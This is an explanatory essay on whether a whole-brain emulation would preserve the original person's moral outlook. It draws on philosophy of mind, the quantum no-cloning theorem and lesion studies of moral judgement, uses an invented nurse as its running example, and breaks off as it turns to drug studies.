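# Whether uploaded human minds would keep their moral views

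## What an uploaded mind is, and what keeping one's moral views would mean

Mind uploading is a hypothetical way of moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer. The most discussed method is whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of one particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The resulting mind is called an upload, and the person whose brain was scanned is called the original. Nobody has yet uploaded a human being or any other mammal. Complete maps of neurons and their connections, called connectomes, exist only for small animals such as roundworms and fruit flies, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

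The idea of uploading is older than the electronic computer. In 1929 the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined synthetic parts replacing brain cells one at a time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularised the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) explained that he was motivated by the prospect that people who stayed biological would end up watching their own machines without understanding them. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out an engineering plan listing the scanning, modelling and computing abilities that uploading would require. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed uploading in a long 2010 paper on machines more intelligent than people. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from that paper, Chalmers (2014) asks whether an upload would be conscious and whether it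 would be the same person as the original. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, raise the same two questions about a program with roughly the original's personality, memories and ways of thinking, then discuss how fast such minds might run and how quickly they might multiply.

None of these works is mainly about whether moral views would survive uploading. The 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's plan set ethics and identity aside, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the preservation of personality. Chalmers's two questions do not cover it either, because an upload could be conscious, and even be the same person, but no longer care about honesty.

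### From a brain to a running program

Emulation begins with preserving the brain and imaging it. Laboratories now do this with small samples by chemically fixing the tissue after death, cutting it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice under an electron microscope. The procedure destroys the brain, but the images are sharp enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

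Software then aligns the slices and traces each neuron's branches from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that it omits a lot, because electron microscopy reveals very little of the brain's chemistry, including which transmitter a cell releases, which receptors the receiving cell has, and which channels are in a cell's membrane. These details determine how strong a connection is and how readily a cell fires.

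The third step turns the map into a working model. Each neuron gets a set of equations, which may simply add up the inputs and fire at a threshold, or may track the currents through individual types of ion channel. The synapses need rules for growing stronger or weaker with use, or the upload couldn't learn. If researchers recorded the brain's activity while the original was alive, they can adjust the model until it reproduces the recordings. Otherwise they have to infer the missing values from the brain's structure, which leaves many of them uncertain.

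Modellers would not need to understand the mind they were copying. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of the parts, plus the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, could be enough, just as a programmer can emulate an old computer without understanding the games that run on it. Modellers could copy an honest woman without locating her honesty in her brain. This is much of the appeal of uploading as a way to carry values into a machine. It also means that nobody could confirm that the values had transferred by inspecting the model, because nobody would know which part to inspect.

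Last, the model needs a body and a world. The body may be a robot or a simulated body in a virtual environment. Either way, something has to translate the model's motor signals into movement and turn sights, sounds and hormone levels into signals the model can receive. Sandberg and Bostrom consider this necessary for any upload meant to run for long, since people cut off from sensation and movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

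How closely must the model match? Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal answer. Let *x*(*t*) stand for the state of the brain at time *t*, and *I* for its inputs. The brain moves from state to state by some rule *f* and produces behaviour *O* by some rule *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system simulates the brain if it behaves the same way, within some tolerance, when it starts from a similar state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also the same as *f* once the two sets of states are matched up. An emulation therefore does what the original would do, for the same underlying reasons.

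Brains probably do not fit the strict version, because their activity is likely to be chaotic, so tiny differences between model and brain would grow until the two diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom use a looser standard: the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, and its behaviour should stay within the range expected of the original. That standard suits moral views fairly well, because someone torn over a hard choice might have decided differently on another morning. If an upload decided differently, that would not by itself mean it had lost the original's values.

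Chalmers describes three routes to an upload:

- Destructive uploading, which he says many expect to come first, freezes the brain, records it layer by layer and loads the result into a computer.
- Gradual uploading sends tiny devices into a living brain, where each learns to imitate one neuron and then replaces it, until no biological neurons remain.
- Non-destructive uploading would record the brain in enough detail while leaving it intact, and no existing technology comes near to doing so.

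The uploading method affects what anyone could learn about the upload's morals. Non-destructive uploading leaves the original alive, so friends could put the same dilemma to both. Gradual uploading allows checks along the way. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec imagines a robot surgeon who models a clump of about 100 neurons and gives the conscious patient a button that switches between the clump and its simulation. The surgeon removes the cells and moves on to the next clump only when the patient notices no difference. This check is limited because the patient judges each step with a mind that earlier steps have already altered, and many changes, each too small to notice, could add up to a different set of concerns.

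### What sets an upload apart from other AI

Most AI systems are designed from scratch rather than copied from a person, so their goals come from their design and training and could be almost anything. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against asking whether "AIs" will be good or evil, because the term covers a vast space of possible designs, presumably far larger than the space of human minds, which all share one brain architecture. If the copying works, an upload starts at a known point in the human part of that space, with the mind of the person who was copied.

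Brain-inspired AI differs from an uploaded mind because it doesn't copy a particular person's brain. Artificial neural networks borrow the general idea of simple units that learn by changing their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues set out a scale that ranks models by how closely they resemble a brain. At the bottom are networks with random or artificial wiring, a single type of neuron and no neuromodulators, the brain chemicals such as serotonin that change how large groups of neurons respond. At the top are models with a complete and verified connectome, many types of cell and several interacting neuromodulators. A network at the bottom may be highly capable, but there is no person whose moral views it could keep.

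A chatbot is the comparison most likely to mislead, because it can sound like a particular person. Moravec foresaw a computer that a person wears for years while it learns to anticipate their every response, until it can fool their friends on the telephone. He considered this another way of transferring the mind, but Zanichelli and colleagues would class it as a simulation. Their own example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model reproduces the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

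Sandberg and Bostrom quantify the shortfall. A lifetime of recorded experience comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, out of some 10²² possible connections. Specifying just which connections exist would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits if the wiring followed no pattern, or about fourteen times the size of the recording. Real wiring does follow patterns, so the true gap is smaller.

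The argument also proves less about morals than about memories. Predicting what someone would call right or wrong takes much less information than rebuilding her brain, and a good mimic might do it well. The mimic would go wrong in situations unlike any in the record, and wherever the person's behaviour differs from what she writes. For example, many people praise patience in their diaries but shout at their children, and an emulation should reproduce both.

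### The parts of a moral outlook

"Moral views" can refer to at least four parts of a person's moral outlook: verdicts on particular cases, principles the person can state, moral feelings, and conduct. An upload could keep some of these and lose others. To keep them separate, this section uses an invented example, Ruth, a sixty-year-old hospital nurse with a grown daughter.

Ruth's verdicts are her opinions about particular cases. She thinks, for example, that it is wrong for a surgeon to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient who has asked for it, and that a patient may refuse treatment even if refusing will kill him.

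When asked for her reasons, Ruth says you should never deceive people who depend on you. This principle does not explain all her moral judgments. When her dying father asked about his dog, which had died a week earlier, she told him it was fine, and she still thinks she was right. A machine that held only her stated rule would classify her lie as wrong.

Her moral feelings include guilt when she has been short with a frightened patient and anger when a colleague mocks one. These feelings affect her thoughts and actions. Guilt, for example, keeps her attention on what she did and pushes her to apologise. She also experiences these feelings consciously. A system could in principle have the same pattern of attention and behaviour without feeling anything, and whether an upload would be such a system depends on the answer to Chalmers's question about consciousness.

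Conduct is what she does, mostly without deliberating. She stays after her shift with dying patients who have no family, and she reports her own medication errors, including those nobody else would have found.

Suppose now that the scan of Ruth's brain captures the wiring but misses much of the chemistry, so the upload's neuromodulators work differently from hers. The upload gives the same verdicts as Ruth on every case and states the same principle, so its answers on a questionnaire match hers. But it no longer feels guilt, and when it makes a medication error one night, it feels no push to report it and doesn't. It has kept Ruth's verdicts and principles but lost the guilt and some of the conduct that depended on it.

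An upload with the opposite damage might be unable to state Ruth's principle or explain why deceiving patients is wrong, yet still report its errors and sit with the dying. Anyone who tested it by interview would conclude that her morals had not survived, even though its conduct on the ward would suggest that they had.

A third upload might reproduce Ruth's mind perfectly but run in a virtual office with no patients, where it would have no occasion to use her habits. Calling that a loss of outlook would be premature. The habits might return as soon as the upload had a ward to work on, though they might not if it had gone years without one.

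How far these parts of a moral outlook can separate in real brains is an empirical question. But the cases already show that agreeing with everything the original person believed is at most half of keeping her outlook. Whether an upload keeps an outlook is also a separate question from whether that outlook is good, since a faithful upload of a cruel man is cruel.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether Ruth's moral views would survive uploading has three parts: whether the upload starts with her outlook, whether it keeps that outlook after living as software, and whether the upload is Ruth.

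Whether the upload starts with Ruth's moral views depends on fidelity, meaning how closely its workings and behaviour match hers. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a ranked set of success criteria, some more useful here than others. An "individual brain emulation" must resemble the original's brain activity more than any other brain's, and retain most of the original's memories and skills. An upload could meet that criterion and lack Ruth's compassion, since it might still be closer to Ruth than to anyone else. A stricter criterion requires that people who knew the original be unable to tell whether the original or the upload is answering them. That would thoroughly test whether the upload kept Ruth's verdicts and principles, but it would test whether the upload behaved as she did only if those people saw it act when something was at stake.

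Once the upload is running, the comparison changes, because the living Ruth would also have changed over time. People change their minds for good reasons and bad. An upload that differs from Ruth as she was on the day of the scan may have changed no more than she would have in the same number of years. Those years could pass very quickly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so that it experiences one second on the clock as about 17 minutes. At that speed, it would experience ten years in less than four days, and its opinions could change as much in that time as a person's do in a decade.

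Who holds the outlook is a separate question from both. Chalmers imagines a non-destructive upload of himself that leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and observes that BioDave would naturally regard himself as Dave and DigiDave as a copy. Philosophers disagree about whether BioDave would be right. The answer matters little for most of Ruth's views, since a copy would think it just as wrong to deceive a patient. But Ruth also wants her own daughter to be safe, which is a self-referring value, meaning that its object depends on who holds it. The upload would feel a mother's devotion to the daughter either way, but she would be its own child only if the upload is Ruth.

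## Why an exact copy should start with the original's values, and the objections

The case for expecting Ruth's upload to start with her moral outlook is short. It turns on her brain's functional organisation, meaning the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever material the parts consist of. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ruth's moral dispositions depend on the functional organisation of her brain.
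2. A good enough emulation reproduces that organisation.
3. Therefore, at the moment it starts, the upload is disposed to judge and act as Ruth would in the same situation.

A disposition is a fact about what someone would do in a given situation. Ruth is disposed to report her medication errors even in a month when she makes none. So the conclusion can be true of an upload that has not yet done anything.

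Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, reached a similar conclusion without giving the steps. He wrote that one could in principle imagine an emulation so faithful that it would "retain all the beliefs, desires, and personality of the uploaded individual". But he thought a cruder process would probably come first and yield a "distorted human-ish mind", and that even before then the research would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI. An imperfect scan could distort Ruth's values in many ways, but the argument above concerns a scan that misses nothing relevant to them.

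### Whether organisation is what matters

Chalmers separates properties that depend only on a system's organisation from those that don't. A simulated computer is a computer because being a computer depends only on organisation, but a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet because wetness depends on something else.

A system's functional organisation includes the way its inputs lead to its outputs. If two systems have exactly the same organisation and someone asks both about a surgeon who hid a diagnosis, both will give the same answer. The claim that moral dispositions depend on functional organisation is therefore close to true by definition for conduct and spoken verdicts. It is much more open to dispute for guilt and anger, and for whether the spoken verdict expresses anyone's opinion.

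One objection is that the relevant organisation extends beyond the brain. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a sceptical paper about whole brain emulation, considers theories on which a person's body, or even their phone, is part of their mind. He does not think these theories create a deep problem. If engineers could copy a whole brain, giving the copy a body and some objects to handle would be a small job by comparison. The premise needs only a slight amendment to cover the signals that pass between brain and body.

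### Whether a simulation can hold views

A more radical objection is that an upload would produce outputs but have no moral views. The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument for this in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

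Searle also considered a program that imitates a brain neuron by neuron. In that version, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, and he still understands no Chinese. If Searle is right, Ruth's upload would produce the words Ruth would use to condemn the surgeon, but it would not understand them or hold the view they express.

Chalmers argues that silicon could support consciousness. He points out that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he sees no difference in principle that would let only neurons do it. He then asks what would happen to a person's consciousness during gradual uploading.

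Suppose engineers do this to Ruth, and each new part works exactly as the old one did. Her behaviour never changes, including what she says about her feelings. By the end, her consciousness must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed throughout.

If her consciousness vanished suddenly, it vanished when one particular part was replaced. The engineers could rerun the procedure and replace that part in ten smaller pieces. Her consciousness would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish with one of them, in which case they could divide that piece again. Anyone who maintains that it vanished suddenly must eventually say that replacing one neuron, or something smaller, turned a fully conscious woman into an unconscious machine. Chalmers thinks this is extremely unlikely.

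If Ruth's consciousness faded, she would at some stage feel only a trace of guilt after snapping at a patient, yet sincerely tell a colleague that she felt terrible. She would be conscious and reasoning as she always had, but badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds that implausible too. He concludes that her consciousness would most probably stay, and that a full upload with the same organisation would also be conscious.

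The argument rests on judgements of plausibility, and Chalmers concedes it is logically possible that the procedure would turn everyone into zombies, beings that behave normally but experience nothing. He predicts that few people would take this possibility seriously once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. He is probably right, but their lack of concern would be weak evidence that the relatives were conscious, because the relatives would behave the same way whether or not they felt anything.

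Searle's defenders can also reject the step from Ruth's half-replaced brain to a program on a separate computer. Chalmers answers that the two differ only in where the processing happens, since the new parts could send their signals by radio to a computer outside her skull. Someone who thinks consciousness requires particular biological processes will say that hers was already disappearing as parts of her brain were replaced, before any processing moved outside her skull.

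The dispute matters a great deal for how people ought to treat an upload. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two beings have the same moral status if they differ only in their material and have the same functions and conscious experience. Unlike Searle, they think a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, so they would give Ruth's upload the same moral status as Ruth. They add that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give it. If Searle is right, the upload lacks Ruth's conscious experience, and deleting it may not wrong anyone.

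The dispute matters much less for predicting what the upload will do. A hospital manager who wants to know whether it will lie to patients can leave consciousness aside. Both philosophers should expect a program with exactly Ruth's organisation to say what Ruth would have said, and they would disagree only about whether anyone meant the words.

### Whether the wiring is enough

Mandelbaum gives several reasons to doubt that copying a brain's connectome would copy the mind. If he is right, the copy's conduct would differ from the original's too.

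The most concrete objection is that a wiring diagram leaves out the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators can switch a whole circuit on or off, or change a neuron from firing steadily to firing in bursts. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Researchers mapped the worm's connections in 1986, and Mandelbaum says they still have little idea what the connections are for. The diagram also omits hormones from the adrenal and sex glands, although testosterone and cortisol levels help predict aggression. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections. A copy of the wiring alone would therefore not determine whether Ruth's upload was patient or short-tempered.

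Mandelbaum also takes seriously a biological theory of consciousness, defended by the philosopher Ned Block, that says experience depends on the particular electrical and chemical machinery of brains. Block's evidence includes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When a cue picked out one row after the letters had disappeared, people could name three or four letters from that row, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve.

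Block infers that the participants consciously saw all twelve letters but could report only a few. If so, one leading functional theory is wrong to hold that being conscious of something is simply having it available for reasoning and speech. Other researchers interpret the experiment differently. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

He then argues that an upload without feelings might not act either. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so the upload might have no desires, and without desires it would have no reason to do anything. It might not even have beliefs, because many philosophers think that part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. Some add that beliefs matter to the people who hold them, so contrary evidence feels bad. On that view, an upload that couldn't feel bad would have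 no beliefs. Mandelbaum compares the result to a giant calculator that nobody knows how to control. In Ruth's case, the upload would have lost her guilt, her urge to confess and even her opinion that deceiving patients is wrong.

The best reply to the point about chemistry is that an emulation is more than a wiring diagram. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, which Mandelbaum quotes, requires a model to contain all the relevant properties of the brain. If serotonin levels affect how Ruth treats frightened patients, an emulation that omits serotonin is not good enough. Mandelbaum anticipates this reply, suggesting that people who think the mind is a matter of organisation could look for the relevant organisation below the level of neurons, perhaps in biochemistry.

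He thinks this defence makes emulation much harder to achieve. The appeal of emulation was that engineers could copy a fairly simple description of the brain and ignore the rest. The finer the detail they need, the more they must scan and compute, and if they need every molecule, he thinks the project is hopeless for the foreseeable future. This difficulty makes it less likely that anyone will ever have a good enough emulation, but it doesn't count against the claim that such an emulation would have Ruth's dispositions.

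The argument about motivation fails against an exact functional copy. If the felt quality of guilt affects which neurons fire, an emulation whose parts all fire as Ruth's neurons would have fired has reproduced that effect. If it doesn't, its absence cannot stop the upload from reporting an error. Either way, the upload reports the error. Mandelbaum's calculator would have to be an emulation whose parts behave differently from the originals, as one should expect when the wiring is copied without the chemistry. He could still insist that the exact copy only acts as though it had real desires, but that returns to Searle's objection, and the upload would still behave the same way on the ward.

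### Whether physics allows an exact copy

Even if organisation is what matters, a machine might not be able to reproduce all of it. Chalmers acknowledges that if a neuron responded to its inputs in a way that no computer could calculate, no program could duplicate it. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that brains have abilities beyond any computer's, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff attribute them to quantum effects in tiny structures inside cells. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects their theory but suggests another way quantum physics might limit copying.

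Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, starts from the no-cloning theorem, a result in quantum mechanics which rules out any procedure for making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, whose state is a combination of 0 and 1:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The numbers α and β determine how likely a measurement is to give 0 or 1. A copying machine would take this qubit and a blank one, and produce two qubits in the original state:

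(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

Two copies of the qubit α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ would have a joint state containing α², αβ and β². Quantum mechanics allows only linear changes, which never square α and β or multiply them together. A machine that correctly copied 0 and 1 would therefore turn this qubit into α|00⟩ + β|11⟩, which is not two copies of it. Measuring the qubit first does not help, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

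Ordinary computer files do not have this problem, so whether it applies to Ruth depends on which kind of information makes her who she is. Aaronson describes how quantum details might influence a decision. A photon with slightly different energy nudges a few molecules near an ion channel, the channel opens, a neuron fires that otherwise would not have, and the difference spreads. He speculates that some of these details go back to the beginning of the universe without leaving any trace that an observer could measure separately. If so, an observer could not even work out the odds of what a person would choose. Aaronson is sceptical of this picture, but he offers it because future research could test it, for instance by finding out whether such a difference takes seconds, hours or days to change what a brain does.

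The best reply comes from Cerullo (2016), who interviews Aaronson in *Scott Aaronson on the Relevance of Quantum Mechanics to Brain Preservation, Uploading, and Identity*. Cerullo argues that memory and personality seem to lie in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, which classical physics describes completely. This makes them more like the data on a disc than like a qubit. Cerullo adds that cells copy information at a similarly tiny scale whenever they duplicate their DNA. Aaronson answers that he doesn't know whether classical physics completely describes everything that matters about a person.

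However, Aaronson accepts in his 2013 essay that there is overwhelming evidence that the brain computes and stores information classically at the scales neuroscientists mostly study. He tells Cerullo that he sees no reason why someone couldn't build a second brain that fooled many people and acted like the original in most situations, though not in all of them if his speculation is right. In a later talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he distinguishes a "pretty good" imitation of someone from a new instance of that person, and thinks the theorem might forbid only the new instance.

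It seems that even an imperfect copy could preserve a person's moral character. Ruth has refused to deceive her patients for forty years, through fevers, sleepless nights and the constant turnover of molecules in her body. If that trait depended on the exact quantum state of her brain, it would not have lasted a day. The quantum details that cannot be copied would probably matter only when she is evenly divided about a decision, such as whether to tell a family about a doctor's mistake that did no harm.

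Even if a brain did rely on quantum information, the theorem might not prevent someone from copying it. Gidney (2016), a programmer writing on his blog, observes that such information has to interact with the rest of the brain to affect behaviour, and that this contact might eventually allow someone to duplicate it. He adds that a constant supply of new unknown states from outside could stop the copying from ever finishing. The theorem also allows moving a state. Quantum teleportation can transfer one exactly, but it destroys the original, so there would never be two Ruths at once.

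### When identical values conflict

If Ruth and an exact copy of her existed at the same time, their shared values would bring them into conflict, and better scanning could not prevent it. Suppose a non-destructive scan leaves Ruth alive, and her upload starts with exactly her values and runs in a robot body. Both want to go home to Ruth's house, and the upload remembers choosing the kitchen tiles and paying off the mortgage. There is only one house, and each wants to live in it as its owner.

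The desire to live in one's own house is a self-referring value, which philosophers also call indexical, after words such as "I" and "here". It has the form "*x* lives in *x*'s house", where *x* is whoever has the desire. Ruth wants Ruth to live in the house and the upload wants the upload to live there, so satisfying one desire frustrates the other.

Impartial values do not refer to the person who holds them. Ruth and her upload both want doctors to stop deceiving patients, and if either achieves this, both are satisfied. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI whose goals are non-indexical in this way produces a population of agents with identical motives. A thousand uploads of Ruth could campaign together for honesty in hospitals, even though they would conflict if each wanted to live in her house.

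Ruth's love for her daughter is partly of each kind. Both Ruths want this particular young woman to be safe, and either would be glad if the other pulled her out of the way of a car. But each also wants to be the one she calls on Sundays, and to sit beside her at her wedding as her mother. Chalmers's example of BioDave and DigiDave has the same structure. He thinks it natural to say that BioDave keeps the right to Dave's possessions and friends, although DigiDave remembers acquiring both.

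Indexical values include moral obligations as well as selfish wishes. Bostrom and Shulman point out that parents can have special obligations to their own children while accepting that other people's children matter just as much. Many people also think they should keep their own promises. If Ruth promises to feed a neighbour's cat and is then copied, both Ruths will feel bound to do it, and the cat may be fed twice. That is harmless, but it would not be harmless for a mother and her copy to each have the right to decide about a young child's medical treatment.

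*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay whose author hopes to use uploading to make AI safe, considers how serious such conflicts might be. The author expects that he and his upload would both want to prevent human extinction and protect his family, and that they would be fond of each other. He is less sure about his wish to take part in these efforts personally. For example, he wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems himself, and would not be satisfied if someone else solved them. An upload's values would have to "re-center" on the upload, and he thinks this can fail when they are highly indexical, meaning that they refer to the person who holds them. He also imagines an original who forces an upload to work constantly without reward, and an upload that tries to take back the life it regards as its own. A completely selfless altruist, by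 contrast, should have no conflict with his upload. These predictions rest mostly on the author's sense of how he himself would behave, so they may not hold for other people's uploads.

Ruth could try to settle the matter before the scan by sincerely deciding that, if there are ever two of her, the biological one should keep the house. That rule contains no *x*, so both Ruths will hold it, and when the upload learns that it is the copy, it should accept having to live elsewhere. Whether it leaves depends on how Ruth behaves when following her principles means giving something up. If she tended to agree to a fair division and then resent her share, her upload will too.

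The original argument therefore proves only that if an emulation reproduces everything in Ruth's brain that affects how she judges and acts, it will start out disposed to judge and act as she would in its place. Within a minute, someone may tell the upload that it is a copy and that Ruth still lives in the house it remembers as its own. Ruth has never had to respond to news like that, and from then on the two will learn from different experiences.

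## What in the brain and body moral judgement depends on

No one knows everything an emulation would have to reproduce to preserve Ruth's moral outlook. The most useful evidence comes from people whose brains have been affected by an injury, a drug or a magnetic pulse, because these can change one component of moral judgement without changing most of the others.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

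The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain near the midline, sends signals to deeper regions that produce the bodily changes of emotion, such as a racing heart. Adults with damage to it usually keep their intelligence and can still explain what their society counts as right and wrong, but they feel much less compassion, shame and guilt.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested whether such people also judge differently. They recruited six patients, four with damage from a burst artery and two from the removal of a tumour. They compared them with twelve people with damage to parts of the brain less involved in emotion, and twelve healthy people. A psychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated each patient's capacity for guilt from interviews and relatives' reports. Five of the six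 were severely impaired and the other mildly.

All participants read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would carry out a proposed action. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The patients said yes more often than the other participants on the personal dilemmas, but answered like them on the rest.

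Even on the personal dilemmas, the patients differed from the comparison groups only in the hard cases. Eight of the dilemmas were easy, and almost everyone in the comparison groups gave the same answer. Every patient gave that answer too, for instance that they would not abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. People disagreed about the other thirteen, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of other people. On each of these, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group said yes.

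The researchers measured the gap with an odds ratio. If *p* is the chance that a patient says yes and *q* is the chance that a healthy person does, then:

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

On the hard dilemmas, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.70 times those of healthy people and 5.38 times those of people with other brain damage. If a healthy person had a 50 per cent chance of saying yes to a dilemma, a patient would have about an 82 per cent chance. These figures are imprecise because there were only six patients, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

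Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they could state, such as saving as many people as possible and not hurting anyone. Those rules are enough in easy cases, but they conflict in hard ones, where a strong aversion to the harmful act helps most people decide. The patients lacked much of that aversion.

Ruth's lie to her dying father about his dog was a hard case of this kind. If her upload kept her rule against deception but lost much of her compassion, it might conclude that she should have told him the dog was dead. The example of an upload that loses guilt but keeps all of Ruth's verdicts was therefore probably unrealistic. The upload would keep her verdicts in easy cases but change some of them in hard ones.

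Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine more studies, including studies of patients with head injuries and frontotemporal dementia. Families of people with this dementia, a disease of the frontal lobes, often say that their relative has become someone else. The main disputes are about what the finding means.

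One difficulty comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, although accepting would leave them better off. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a general loss of emotion cannot explain both results. It also points out that the game involved real money, whereas nobody knows what the patients would do on a real bridge. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage weakens concern for others but also makes it harder for patients to control their anger when someone provokes them directly. That is plausible, but it means that the region does more than produce concern for others. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in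 moral judgment*, consider its precise function still underspecified.

The label "utilitarian" can also mislead, because researchers apply it to anyone willing to harm one person to save several, whatever the reason. Such a person may care a great deal about the people she would save, or may not much mind hurting the victim. Psychologists try to distinguish these reasons with pairs of stories that have the same plot but differ in how much good the harm would do. *Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct*, an experiment on hunger and moral judgement, uses ten such pairs.

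The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles a fraction *U* of a person's answers, and that in the remaining cases she rejects the harm with probability *D*. Let *R*₁ be how often she rejects harm that serves no greater good, and *R*₂ how often she rejects harm that does. Then:

*U* = *R*₁ − *R*₂,  *D* = *R*₂ / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Ruth rejects 90 per cent of the pointless harms and 60 per cent of the useful ones. Her *U* is 0.3 and her *D* is about 0.86. If her upload rejects 70 per cent and 40 per cent, its *U* is still 0.3 but its *D* is only about 0.57. The upload would look more utilitarian than Ruth on the usual test because it is less reluctant to hurt people, not because it cares more about saving lives. The prefrontal patients may have changed in the same way, though their answers to the easy cases show that they had not become indifferent to harm.

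The same injury affects how people judge intentions, which Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) studied directly in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of research on brain injuries, concludes that patients with this injury judge mostly by outcomes. For example, they tend to be lenient about a failed poisoning because nobody died.

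Damage to the hippocampus can push verdicts in the opposite direction. People need this structure, deep in the brain, for memory and for imagining scenes. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016), patients with damage to it on both sides refused to harm one person to save others more often than healthy people did. Their skin responses also showed stronger emotional arousal. An emulation that copied Ruth's prefrontal cortex exactly could still change her verdicts if it copied her hippocampus inaccurately.

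### Damage in infancy

Adults who injure the prefrontal cortex have already had decades of moral education. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review of the social effects of brain injury, discusses two patients in Iowa whose prefrontal damage occurred before they could have had that education. A vehicle ran over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, and neurologists examined them when they were 20 and 23.

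The woman and the man both had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and sometimes attacked people, and neither showed remorse. The woman was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs, and the man took no responsibility for the child he had fathered. When the neurologists gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, as a child of about ten might.

The same team had studied more than 25 people who had suffered comparable injuries as adults. Those patients made bad decisions and often behaved badly, but they seldom stole or became violent, and most of the harm they did was to themselves. In the laboratory they could explain the right thing to do in a social situation, but outside it they often failed to act that way. The two patients injured in infancy could not even explain what was right, and it seems that they had never learned the rules.

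Two cases are limited evidence, and a later comparison of similar patients found that outcomes vary, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes a larger study in which people with early damage made more self-serving judgements that broke moral rules or hurt others. One said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, a report on a man known as B.W., offers a possible explanation. Distant parts of the brain may need a working prefrontal region to develop normally, whereas someone injured later can draw on experience gained before the injury.

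If an upload of Ruth had a faulty prefrontal region, it would resemble the patients injured in adulthood, because the scan would also copy what she had learned over sixty years. It could still explain her principles, even where it no longer followed them. Its later learning is the greater worry, because if it met a moral problem that hospitals have never faced, it would have to work out an answer without the feelings that helped Ruth learn her first answers. If an upload of a small child had the same fault, it might never acquire a moral outlook.

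### Drugs that act on serotonin and other transmitters

Brain injuries are permanent and affect many functions at once, whereas drugs let researchers make smaller, reversible changes. Citalopram, a common antidepressant, slows the removal of the neuromodulator serotonin from the gaps between neurons.

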